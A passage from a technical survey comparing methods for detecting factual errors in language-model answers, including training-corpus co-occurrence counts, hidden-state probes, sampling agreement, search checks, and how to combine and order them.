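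The third test can reject the answer "Chicago". A search for passages with "Obama" and either "born in" or "birthplace", with no city in the query, would mostly return passages that mention Honolulu. A language model would then have to read a sample of them, which takes far more compute than counting passages, and the model could misread one.

The second test is enough to flag the repeated guess about Johnston, because no passage connects her with Portland and the count is therefore zero. But a zero count doesn't prove the answer false. A lucky guess would also have a count of zero if the corpus never mentioned her real birthplace. And because the test matches only names, it would miss the error if a passage mentioned another Brenda Johnston who lived in Portland.

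### Using counts to decide when to search

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, use the first two tests to decide when a model should consult Wikipedia. Before the model answers, a small extractor picks out the names in the question. The system runs a search if these names appear fewer than 1,000 times on average in the training text. After each sentence of the answer, the extractor lists the sentence's claims as a head $h$, a relation $r$ and a tail $t$, such as (Barack Obama, born in, Chicago). The system then counts the passages that contain both names:

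$$\mathrm{cooc}(h,t) = |\{\omega \in \mathcal{P} : h \in \omega \ \text{and}\ t \in \omega\}|$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the training text and $\omega$ is a window of 1,000 tokens. If the count for any pair is zero, the system searches for the head and the relation without the proposed answer, and the model rewrites the sentence.

In one example, a model named Anna Żuławski as the mother of the film director Xawery Żuławski. The two names never appeared together in the training data, so the system ran a search, which led to the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

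Min and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, two datasets that require combining facts. They compared it with alternatives including answering without a search, searching after every sentence, and searching when the model's internal signals suggested uncertainty. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly. The first three models have public training data. For the other four, the researchers used OLMo-2's training text as a substitute.

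| Model | 2WikiMultihopQA, best alternative | 2WikiMultihopQA, QuCo-RAG | HotpotQA, best alternative | HotpotQA, QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 25.3 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 29.7 | 41.7 | 29.7 | 35.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 37.4 | 46.8 | 30.8 | 41.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5 | 38.4 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.9 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.0 | 64.6 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
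| GPT-5-chat | 51.0 | 59.7 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

These scores measure final answers, so they don't show how many errors the counts detected. With OLMo-2-7B, QuCo-RAG got 33% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions right, while a system that searches after every sentence got 21%. That system never skips a search, so some of QuCo-RAG's advantage must come from something other than catching more errors. The query may be one reason, because the other system searches for the model's last sentence, including any error in it.

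A separate analysis directly measured how many false sentences the zero-count test detects. GPT-5.2 identified 183 false sentences in a sample of OLMo-2-7B's wrong answers on HotpotQA and 202 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The test had flagged 52% of the false sentences on HotpotQA and 47% on 2WikiMultihopQA. In about a third of all the false sentences, as in the Chicago error, the two names appeared together in the corpus but the model had stated the wrong relation between them. The analysis doesn't separate errors that the model repeats from those that vary, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

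Min and colleagues also tried a low-compute version of the third test, which flags a sentence if its head, relation and tail never appear as one exact phrase. This raised detection to 81% and 77%, but it may also flag many true sentences. One of their examples reduces a sentence to "Coulson Wallop", "father" and "Nigel Wallop", and hardly anyone would write those words in a row. The check added more than 1,000 searches per 1,000 questions but raised the number of correct answers by only 24 on HotpotQA and 21 on 2WikiMultihopQA.

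### How well counts predict truth

*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared the accuracy of 700 sentences written by Llama-3.1-8B with how often the names in each sentence appeared together in Wikipedia. When the names never appeared together, 24% of the sentences were correct. This share rose with the number of joint appearances, reaching 81% for 20 or more.

The researchers chose sentences by their counts, so these percentages alone don't give a recovery rate or a false-alarm rate. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sentences, 200 have a count of zero and 800 have a count of at least 20. Flagging the zeros would catch 152 of the 304 false sentences, or half, and wrongly flag 48 of the 696 true ones, or 7%. It would miss the other 152 false sentences because their names often appear together.

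Counting how often terms appear together can expose errors that a language model misses. GPT-4o-mini marked as correct a statement that the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York, is 11777 (it is 11779), although the place and the wrong code had a count of zero. Fan and colleagues selected this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often counts catch such errors.

Corpus counts can also be used as rewards in training instead of to check finished answers. In one experiment, a sentence with a zero count lowered the reward by 0.2 and one with a count of at least 20 raised it by 0.1, while a separate reward depended on whether the final answer was correct. With both rewards, Llama-3.2-3B answered 66% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 60% without the counts. This may prevent some errors, but the trained model doesn't consult the corpus when it answers, so any remaining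 errors would still need a detector.

Simple phrase counts are weaker evidence. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) tested them on two models trained on RedPajama. On questions without a supporting passage, the frequency of the question's phrases had an AUROC of only about 0.6, and very common answers were often wrong. A small decision tree that used only the answer's log-probability classified 77% of TriviaQA answers correctly, and adding counts raised this to 78%.

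On Natural Questions, the same addition raised accuracy from 59% to 73%, but that comparison overstates how much the counts help. A plain threshold on the answer's log-probability already reached 64%, results varied a lot between runs, and the version with counts also used the question's log-probability.

Frequency may matter even less in specialized subjects. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a medical concept was and how often models hallucinated its code. The study measured frequency in hospital discharge summaries instead of training data, so it is only indirect evidence about training-data lookup.

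A count above zero is also weaker evidence for common names. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in OLMo-2's corpus and found that a few, such as the United States and France, appear far more often than the rest. A very common name will share a 1,000-token window with many unrelated names. Min and colleagues tried a 50-token window, which should exclude some of these coincidences. The shorter window raised the share of correct answers by 1.3 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 0.4 on HotpotQA, but required more searches.

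### True claims without a match

A true claim can have a count of zero because the corpus uses a different name for the same thing. Min and colleagues give the example of "NYC" and "New York City". They accept such mistakes because an unnecessary search does little harm, but in a detector that warns users, each one is a false alarm. An OR query can cover known aliases. Other languages are harder. *MARS* (2026) points out that even a correct translation of a name may not match the form in the corpus.

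Rewording causes a similar problem for passage searches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers, such as variable names. Each new name broke a match, leaving short fragments that appeared in many documents. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how highly it ranked the true source. Paraphrasing should break exact matches in prose in the same way.

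A model can also combine facts from different documents. Suppose one page names Xawery Żuławski as the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*, and another names Małgorzata Braunek as his mother. It is then true that the director's mother is Braunek, but a search of the training data for the film and her name together may find nothing. QuCo-RAG reduces this problem by instructing the model to write one fact per sentence and checking each fact separately. This doesn't help when the answer gives only the final name.

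The corpus also has a cutoff date. A corpus collected in 2024 can't confirm the result of a match played in 2025, so the operator has to update the index or send recent claims to a web search.

### Using another model's corpus

Many developers don't publish their training data, so an operator often has to use a substitute corpus. QuCo-RAG beat the best alternative by an average of 8.4 points on the three OLMo models, whose own corpus was available, and by 6.5 points on the four models tested with OLMo-2's corpus instead. The models also differ in other ways, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of using a substitute.

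Min and colleagues attribute the gains from using a substitute to its overlap with the training data, since large training corpora draw on many of the same web pages, books and Wikipedia articles. But a substitute could also work because it contains accurate information, whether or not the model trained on it. Fan and colleagues found a clear relationship between counts and truth using only Wikipedia, which fits the accuracy explanation. If that explanation is right, accuracy and coverage should matter more to an operator choosing a substitute than similarity to the model's training data.

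A substitute corpus might be better than the model's own at catching some errors. If a model learned a false birthplace from a web page, its own corpus contains that page, while another corpus might not. But a zero count in a substitute can't show that the model invented the answer, because the passage may have been in the model's training data.

### Grounding and truth

An answer is grounded in the training data if a passage there states it. Both true and false answers can be grounded or ungrounded:

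| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| A passage states it | Obama was born in Honolulu | A misconception copied from a web page |
| No passage states it | A correct inference from two documents | A repeated guess that Johnston was born in Portland |

*HALoGEN* (2025) traced models' errors back to training corpora, with results that varied by task. When models gave the wrong educational background for US senators, the correct information was often in the corpus, so searching for passages about a senator's education could expose many of those errors. But when models recommended software packages that don't exist, the invented names often appeared in the corpus exactly as the models wrote them, so a search could wrongly confirm that the packages exist.

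The result can also depend on how the checker uses the passages. In the invented counts for Obama, 30 passages give Chicago as his birthplace, so a checker that accepts any claim stated in a passage would accept the error. A checker that compares counts would reject it, because 5,000 passages name Honolulu, but would favor a misconception that appeared more often than the truth.

Whether an answer is grounded in the training data is therefore a separate question from whether it is true. A lookup can find a possible source for the answer or show that it has none, but judging whether the answer is true requires evidence about the source's accuracy.

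## Comparing the methods on the same errors and combining them

A detector's score depends heavily on which errors it is tested on. Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored differently on errors that vary across samples and errors that repeat, and the gap was bigger than most studies find between rival methods. A fair comparison therefore has to run the methods on the same answers from the same model, and should sort the errors by type.

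### Fourteen methods on sorted errors

Kim and colleagues did this with 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and asked the methods' developers to run the experiments so that the implementations would be faithful. Each method saw only the original question, never the rewordings that sorted the errors. Seven of the methods are detectors based on uncertainty. The table gives the average share of errors that these seven missed:

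| Kind of error | Sorted with answer-only instructions | Sorted with "I don't know" also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Held false beliefs | 34% | 50% |
| Errors that some rewording corrects | 36% | 36% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 23% | 31% |

The rise from 34% to 50% reflects a change in how errors were grouped, not worse detectors. When the model was allowed to answer "I don't know", most errors previously classified as held false beliefs moved into the expressed-uncertainty group. The few that remain are those the model asserts even when it has that option, and they are the hardest to detect. The miss rate for the two groups together is about 33% under both schemes.

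The seven detectors vary widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 26 points for the 34% average and 34 points for the 50% average. Some detectors must therefore catch most held false beliefs while others catch few. With only seven detectors, the 50% average has a standard error of about 13 points.

A more basic problem is that neither the main text nor the appendix gives false-alarm rates, and without them, catching 66% of held false beliefs could be excellent or worthless. By the bell-curve conversion, a detector that catches 66% has a false-alarm rate of 5% if its AUROC is 0.93, 22% if it is 0.80, and 39% if it is 0.69. Flagging two thirds of all answers at random would also catch about 66% of the held false beliefs.

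Comparing one method's results across kinds of error is safer than comparing different methods, because one method applies the same threshold to every error. Kim and colleagues grouped the seven detectors by the signal they use. The four that read internal states caught held false beliefs more often than errors that some rewording corrects. The two that use the model's stated confidence did worst on held false beliefs and best on expressed uncertainty. Internal states were also the best of the uncertainty signals for held false beliefs, but different thresholds between groups could explain that result. The groups are also very small, and two methods belong to more than one.

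The methods corrected few of the errors they detected. Those that draw on external knowledge corrected about 20% of the held false beliefs they flagged, and the other groups corrected almost none. At that rate, a method that flagged 60% of these errors would correct 12% of the total. The 20% figure doesn't predict how well web search would do, because the external-knowledge group has just three methods, one of which comes from research on editing facts inside a model. Kim and colleagues suggest that correction depends on whether the added information includes the fact that the model lacks.

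### Matching the detector to the cause

Tong and colleagues sort errors into four types and propose a family of detectors for each. They first test whether the model has the relevant knowledge, for example by asking a trivia question without its accompanying text, and then draw six new answers to the original prompt. The last two columns give each type's share of the errors on two of the question sets they used, including DROP, a reading-comprehension set. About 1% of the errors on each set fit no type.

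| Type | What the tests show | Suggested detectors | TriviaQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | The model prefers the wrong answer in the knowledge test | External evidence | 48% | 9% |
| Knowledge deficit | It has no clear preference | Uncertainty, internal states, or evidence that supplies the fact | 37% | 24% |
| Context distraction | It has the knowledge but gets at least five of six new answers wrong | Removing phrases from the input | 11% | 57% |
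| Unstable inference | It has the knowledge and gets two to four of six wrong | Uncertainty or internal states | 2% | 10% |

Wrong knowledge roughly corresponds to a held false belief, and context distraction to an overriding error. On TriviaQA, the label for wrong knowledge depends only on which of two candidate answers the model prefers. The model's answers may still vary between samples on a question with this label, so the 48% is not the share of errors that an agreement check would miss.

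If the scheme is right, the best detector should change with the mixture of errors. Tong and colleagues compared several detectors on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to two sets of questions: ScientistQA, which covers pairs of scientists, and GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems. The detectors included SelfCheckGPT, which measures contradictions between sampled answers, and MiniCheck, which compares claims with supplied evidence.

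| Detector (AUROC) | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing phrases | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Best of three methods that read internal states | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| MiniCheck, comparing two candidate answers | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

DROP fits the scheme well, since most of its errors come from distraction and removing phrases detects them best. GSM8K fits less well, because distraction is again the most common type of error, at 47%, but internal states and SelfCheckGPT both do better than removing phrases. Tong and colleagues explain that a mathematical error can build up over many steps instead of depending on one phrase.

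The phrase-removal method had an advantage on TriviaQA because one of its two candidates was the reference answer, which is a kind of evidence. This may explain why TriviaQA seems to contradict the scheme, with external evidence ranking third even though nearly half of the errors are wrong knowledge. MiniCheck had a similar advantage on ScientistQA, where it had access to full profiles of the scientists.

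A direct test would involve computing a separate AUROC for each type of error. Tong and colleagues have the labels to do this but publish scores only by question set. They also warn that the labels aren't meant for choosing a detector for each answer, since assigning a label requires knowing the correct answer. An operator could still classify a few hundred known errors from a deployment, see which type is most common, and choose detectors suited to that type.

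### Access to internals and access to labels

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. All detectors score the same answers, and those that need several samples share the same five. GPT-4o-mini grades the answers against references, and the benchmark excludes abstentions, so a detector gets no credit for flagging a refusal. The table gives the average AUROC on question answering for some of the detectors:

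| Detector | What it needs | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Hidden states, labeled answers | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| MIND | Hidden states | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| SEP | Hidden states, semantic entropy for training | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CCS | Hidden states | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
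| Semantic entropy | Five samples, token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | Five samples | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The best detectors use hidden states, but using them doesn't guarantee good detection. CCS searches the hidden states, without labels, for a direction that separates true from false, and it did worse than perplexity, which needs only the token probabilities of a single answer. A detector that does well on one model may not do well on another. SEP, a probe trained to predict semantic entropy, scored 15 points lower on one of the two Llama models than on the other.

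SAPLMA's lead is partly due to its labels. Li and colleagues use 60% of each dataset for training, so SAPLMA learns from graded answers to the same kind of question it is tested on. MIND does nearly as well without such labels, so they aren't essential.

In a comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, detectors that generate several answers consistently needed more computation than those that reuse the first answer's probabilities or hidden states. The comparison doesn't separate repeated errors from other errors. Testing on repeated errors alone would probably lower perplexity's detection accuracy the most, because a confident error has low perplexity by definition.

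Liew and colleagues tested several detectors on largely repeated answers. Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.64, as did EigenScore, which uses hidden states across samples. Effective Rank, a related method, had 0.65, and their gradient score had 0.73. Applying a fixed formula to hidden states was thus barely better than semantic entropy on these answers. Tan and colleagues' probes, trained on labeled answers, averaged 0.81 on repeated errors. Their questions and models were different, but the contrast suggests that labels may matter more for repeated errors than for errors in general.

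### The published results side by side

The next table lists the methods in the order they have appeared. Each row has its own test set, so a higher number doesn't mean a better method. The recovery column uses the bell-curve conversion from AUROC and is blank where no study has published an AUROC.

| Method | Errors tested | Models | AUROC, or share caught | Recovery at 10% false alarms | Access | Cost |
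|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Largely repeated | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | 0.58–0.71 | 16–32% | Samples, probabilities | About ten answers |
| Last-token probe | Associated | LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B | 0.63–0.69 | 21–28% | Hidden states, labels | One pass |
| Probe trained mostly on confident errors | Overriding | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B | | | Hidden states, labels | One pass |
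| Probe on the model's own states | Repeated | Four open models | 0.81 | 48% | Hidden states, labels | One pass |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | Repeated | Four open models | 0.86 | 61% | Hidden states of both, labels | Two passes |
| Gradient sensitivity | Largely repeated | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | 0.70–0.78 | 29–43% | Weights | 2 to 2.5 times the entropy baselines |
| Removing phrases, no alternative answer | All, on known facts | Llama, Mistral and Qwen | 0.74–0.87 | 35–61% | Probabilities, internals | Dozens of altered prompts |
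| Rewording the question | All | GPT-3.5 | 0.77–0.81 | 41–49% | Text | 10 to 31 calls |
| Cross-examination, majority vote | All | ChatGPT, GPT-3 | 71–84% at 3–20% false alarms | | Text | About 40 calls |
| A second model's surprise | All | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and others | 0.73–0.75 | 34–37% | Probabilities of the second model | One pass |
| Seven uncertainty detectors | Held false beliefs | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B | 66%, or 50% with "I don't know" allowed | | Varies | |
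| Search (EAVer) | All unsupported claims | Qwen3-8B as checker | 64% at about 12% false alarms | | Text, search engine | About 3 searches per response |
| Zero co-occurrence (QuCo-RAG) | All false sentences in wrong answers | OLMo-2-7B | 47–52% | | Training corpus or a substitute | Lookups in a large index |

Only five rows in the table have both an AUROC and a test on repeated or largely repeated errors, or on associated errors, which often repeat. Of these five methods, only semantic entropy works without access to the model's internals. The table has no results on repeated errors for follow-up questions, search or corpus lookup, which also work on closed models. No row covers a frontier model from 2026.

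### How much two detectors overlap

Two detectors that catch half of the errors each might together catch anywhere from half to all of them. If their scores follow bell curves, we can calculate how much a combination should help. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances between the average false answer and the average correct answer on each detector, in standard deviations, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two scores among answers of the same kind. The best weighted sum of the scores then has

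$$d = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\rho\, d_1 d_2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

If the two detectors' scores are independent, the combined detector's distance is $\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2}$. The gain shrinks as the correlation $\rho$ rises from zero and disappears when $\rho$ equals the weaker detector's distance divided by the stronger one's.

Tong and colleagues combined detectors on GSM8K by stacking. They trained each detector on 80% of the questions, fitted a logistic regression to the scores the detectors gave to held-out questions within that 80%, and tested the combined detector on the remaining 20%. The table compares two of their combinations with what independent detectors would achieve. The last row is from Tan and colleagues.

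| Pair (AUROC) | Each alone | Combined | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing phrases, SelfCheckGPT (GSM8K, Mistral) | 0.759, 0.783 | 0.821 | 0.854 |
| Removing phrases, hidden-state probe (GSM8K, Mistral) | 0.747, 0.696 | 0.761 | 0.800 |
| Probes on two models' hidden states (repeated errors of Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.825, 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.930 |

Combining SelfCheckGPT with phrase removal achieves about half of the possible gain, probably because one compares samples and the other edits the prompt. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the pair's recovery rate is 51%, compared with 43% for the better method alone. Combining the two probes, which look for similar patterns in similar places, achieves less than a tenth of the possible gain. If less similar methods generally combine better, adding a search check to a probe should help more than adding another probe, but none of these pairs includes search.

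The gain on GSM8K is measured over all errors. It would probably be smaller on repeated errors, because SelfCheckGPT adds little when every sample makes the same mistake. Combining detectors does not always help. On ScientistQA, adding SelfCheckGPT to phrase removal produced no gain. On TriviaQA, Tong and colleagues trained one classifier on the features of both phrase removal and a hidden-state probe. It did slightly worse than phrase removal alone for Llama and Mistral, and 3.6 points worse for Qwen.

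A detector can rate correct answers as more suspect than false ones. In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) tested six detectors on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and three of the detectors did this. Anyone combining detectors should first check, on graded answers from the model in question, whether each one rates false answers as more suspect.

### A third check on the thousand answers

In the running example of 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, the agreement check and the probe together miss 86 errors. The operator sends every answer that passed both checks to a search check with an assumed false-alarm rate of 10%.

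| Check | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers left | Right answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 180 | 70 | 120 | 630 |
| Probe | 34 | 63 | 86 | 567 |
| Search, if it catches half | 43 | 57 | 43 | 510 |
| Search, if it catches a fifth | 17 | 57 | 69 | 510 |

The third row shows the result if search finds the errors the probe missed as easily as the ones it caught. The fourth shows the result if the probe and the search miss mostly the same errors. This might happen with popular misconceptions, which the model recalls like facts and many web pages repeat. All three checks together flag 257 wrong answers in the third row and 231 in the fourth. In both rows, they also flag 190 of the 700 right answers, or 27%.

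A reviewer has to check 2.3 warnings to find one more error at the last stage in the better case, and 4.4 in the worse one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do, so it probably is for drug doses but probably isn't for a trivia app.

If the search check catches a large share of the 120 errors, it must also catch some of the 86 that the probe missed. Suppose it would catch 60 of the 120 on its own. Even if these include all 34 that the probe caught, the search check would still find at least 26 of the 86. If it finds only 17 of the 86, it would catch at most 51 of the 120 on its own, or about 43%.

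The probe and the search check may overlap less on some errors. A probe classifies an associated error about a famous person as recall, but the web has plenty of evidence about famous people. A search may find no evidence on a repeated guess about an obscure person, but a probe may still detect the guess from the model's hidden state. A tester could measure the overlap by running both checks on every error in the residue and counting how many are caught by only the probe, only the search, both or neither. With 86 errors left after the probe, the search check's catch rate on them would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

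Flagging an answer whenever either check flags it makes poor use of the two scores. In the better case, the probe and the search together catch 77 of the 120 errors, with 120 false alarms. Under the bell-curve assumption, the search check alone would catch about 79 if its threshold were loosened until it also raised 120 false alarms. A weighted sum of the two scores would catch about 86 if they were independent. But many search checks return only a verdict, with no threshold to loosen, so flagging on either check may be the only choice.

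### Choosing an order

If thresholds stay fixed and any single check can flag an answer, the order of the checks does not change which answers are flagged, but it does change the total compute. An answer that an early check flags needs no further checking, so the checks that use the least compute should come first.

For an open model, a sensible order is:

1. Run a probe on every answer, trained on the model's own graded answers and including as many repeated errors as possible. It costs almost nothing per answer.
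2. Draw ten samples for the answers that pass, and flag those with disagreement.
3. Search for evidence on the answers that pass both checks, with a query that leaves out the proposed answer.
4. If the training data is public, look up the answers for which the search finds nothing. A count of zero for the two names together suggests a repeated guess.

An operator who has no graded answers can't train the probe and should start with the samples. Gradient scores and phrase removal could replace or supplement the probe, but they take more computation per answer and work only on some kinds of questions.

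For a closed model:

1. Draw ten samples and flag disagreement.
2. Ask a model from another company the same question, and flag a different answer. If the operator has collected enough of the closed model's repeated errors, a probe on an open model can read the answers instead.
3. Search for evidence on the answers that pass.

Two to four rewordings could go between the first two steps to expose overriding errors. Cross-examination with a majority vote needs too many calls to be a routine check.

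Some systems choose a detector for each input to save money. Cherif reports that such a routing method cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 with minimal loss of quality, but quality was already low, since the best detector in that test had an AUROC of only 0.69. A router that sends easy-looking questions to the weakest check could also let through the confident errors that the later checks are meant to catch.

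In high-stakes use, the operator should search for evidence on every answer, including those that another check has already flagged, because this also helps remove false alarms. Here, the agreement check and the probe have already flagged 214 wrong answers and 133 right ones. Suppose the search finds convincing support for 80% of the right ones and mistakenly for 10% of the wrong ones. Clearing the warnings on these answers would leave 193 wrong and 27 right answers flagged, and the share of warnings that are correct would rise from 62% to 88%. But it would approve 21 errors that the earlier checks had caught, so a person should read the supporting passage before clearing a warning.

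A person should also review a random sample of the answers that pass every check. In the worse case above, 69 of the 579 accepted answers (12%) are wrong. Checking 200 accepted answers against independent sources would estimate that rate to within about 5 percentage points, and the errors found this way are the most useful ones to add to the probe's training data.
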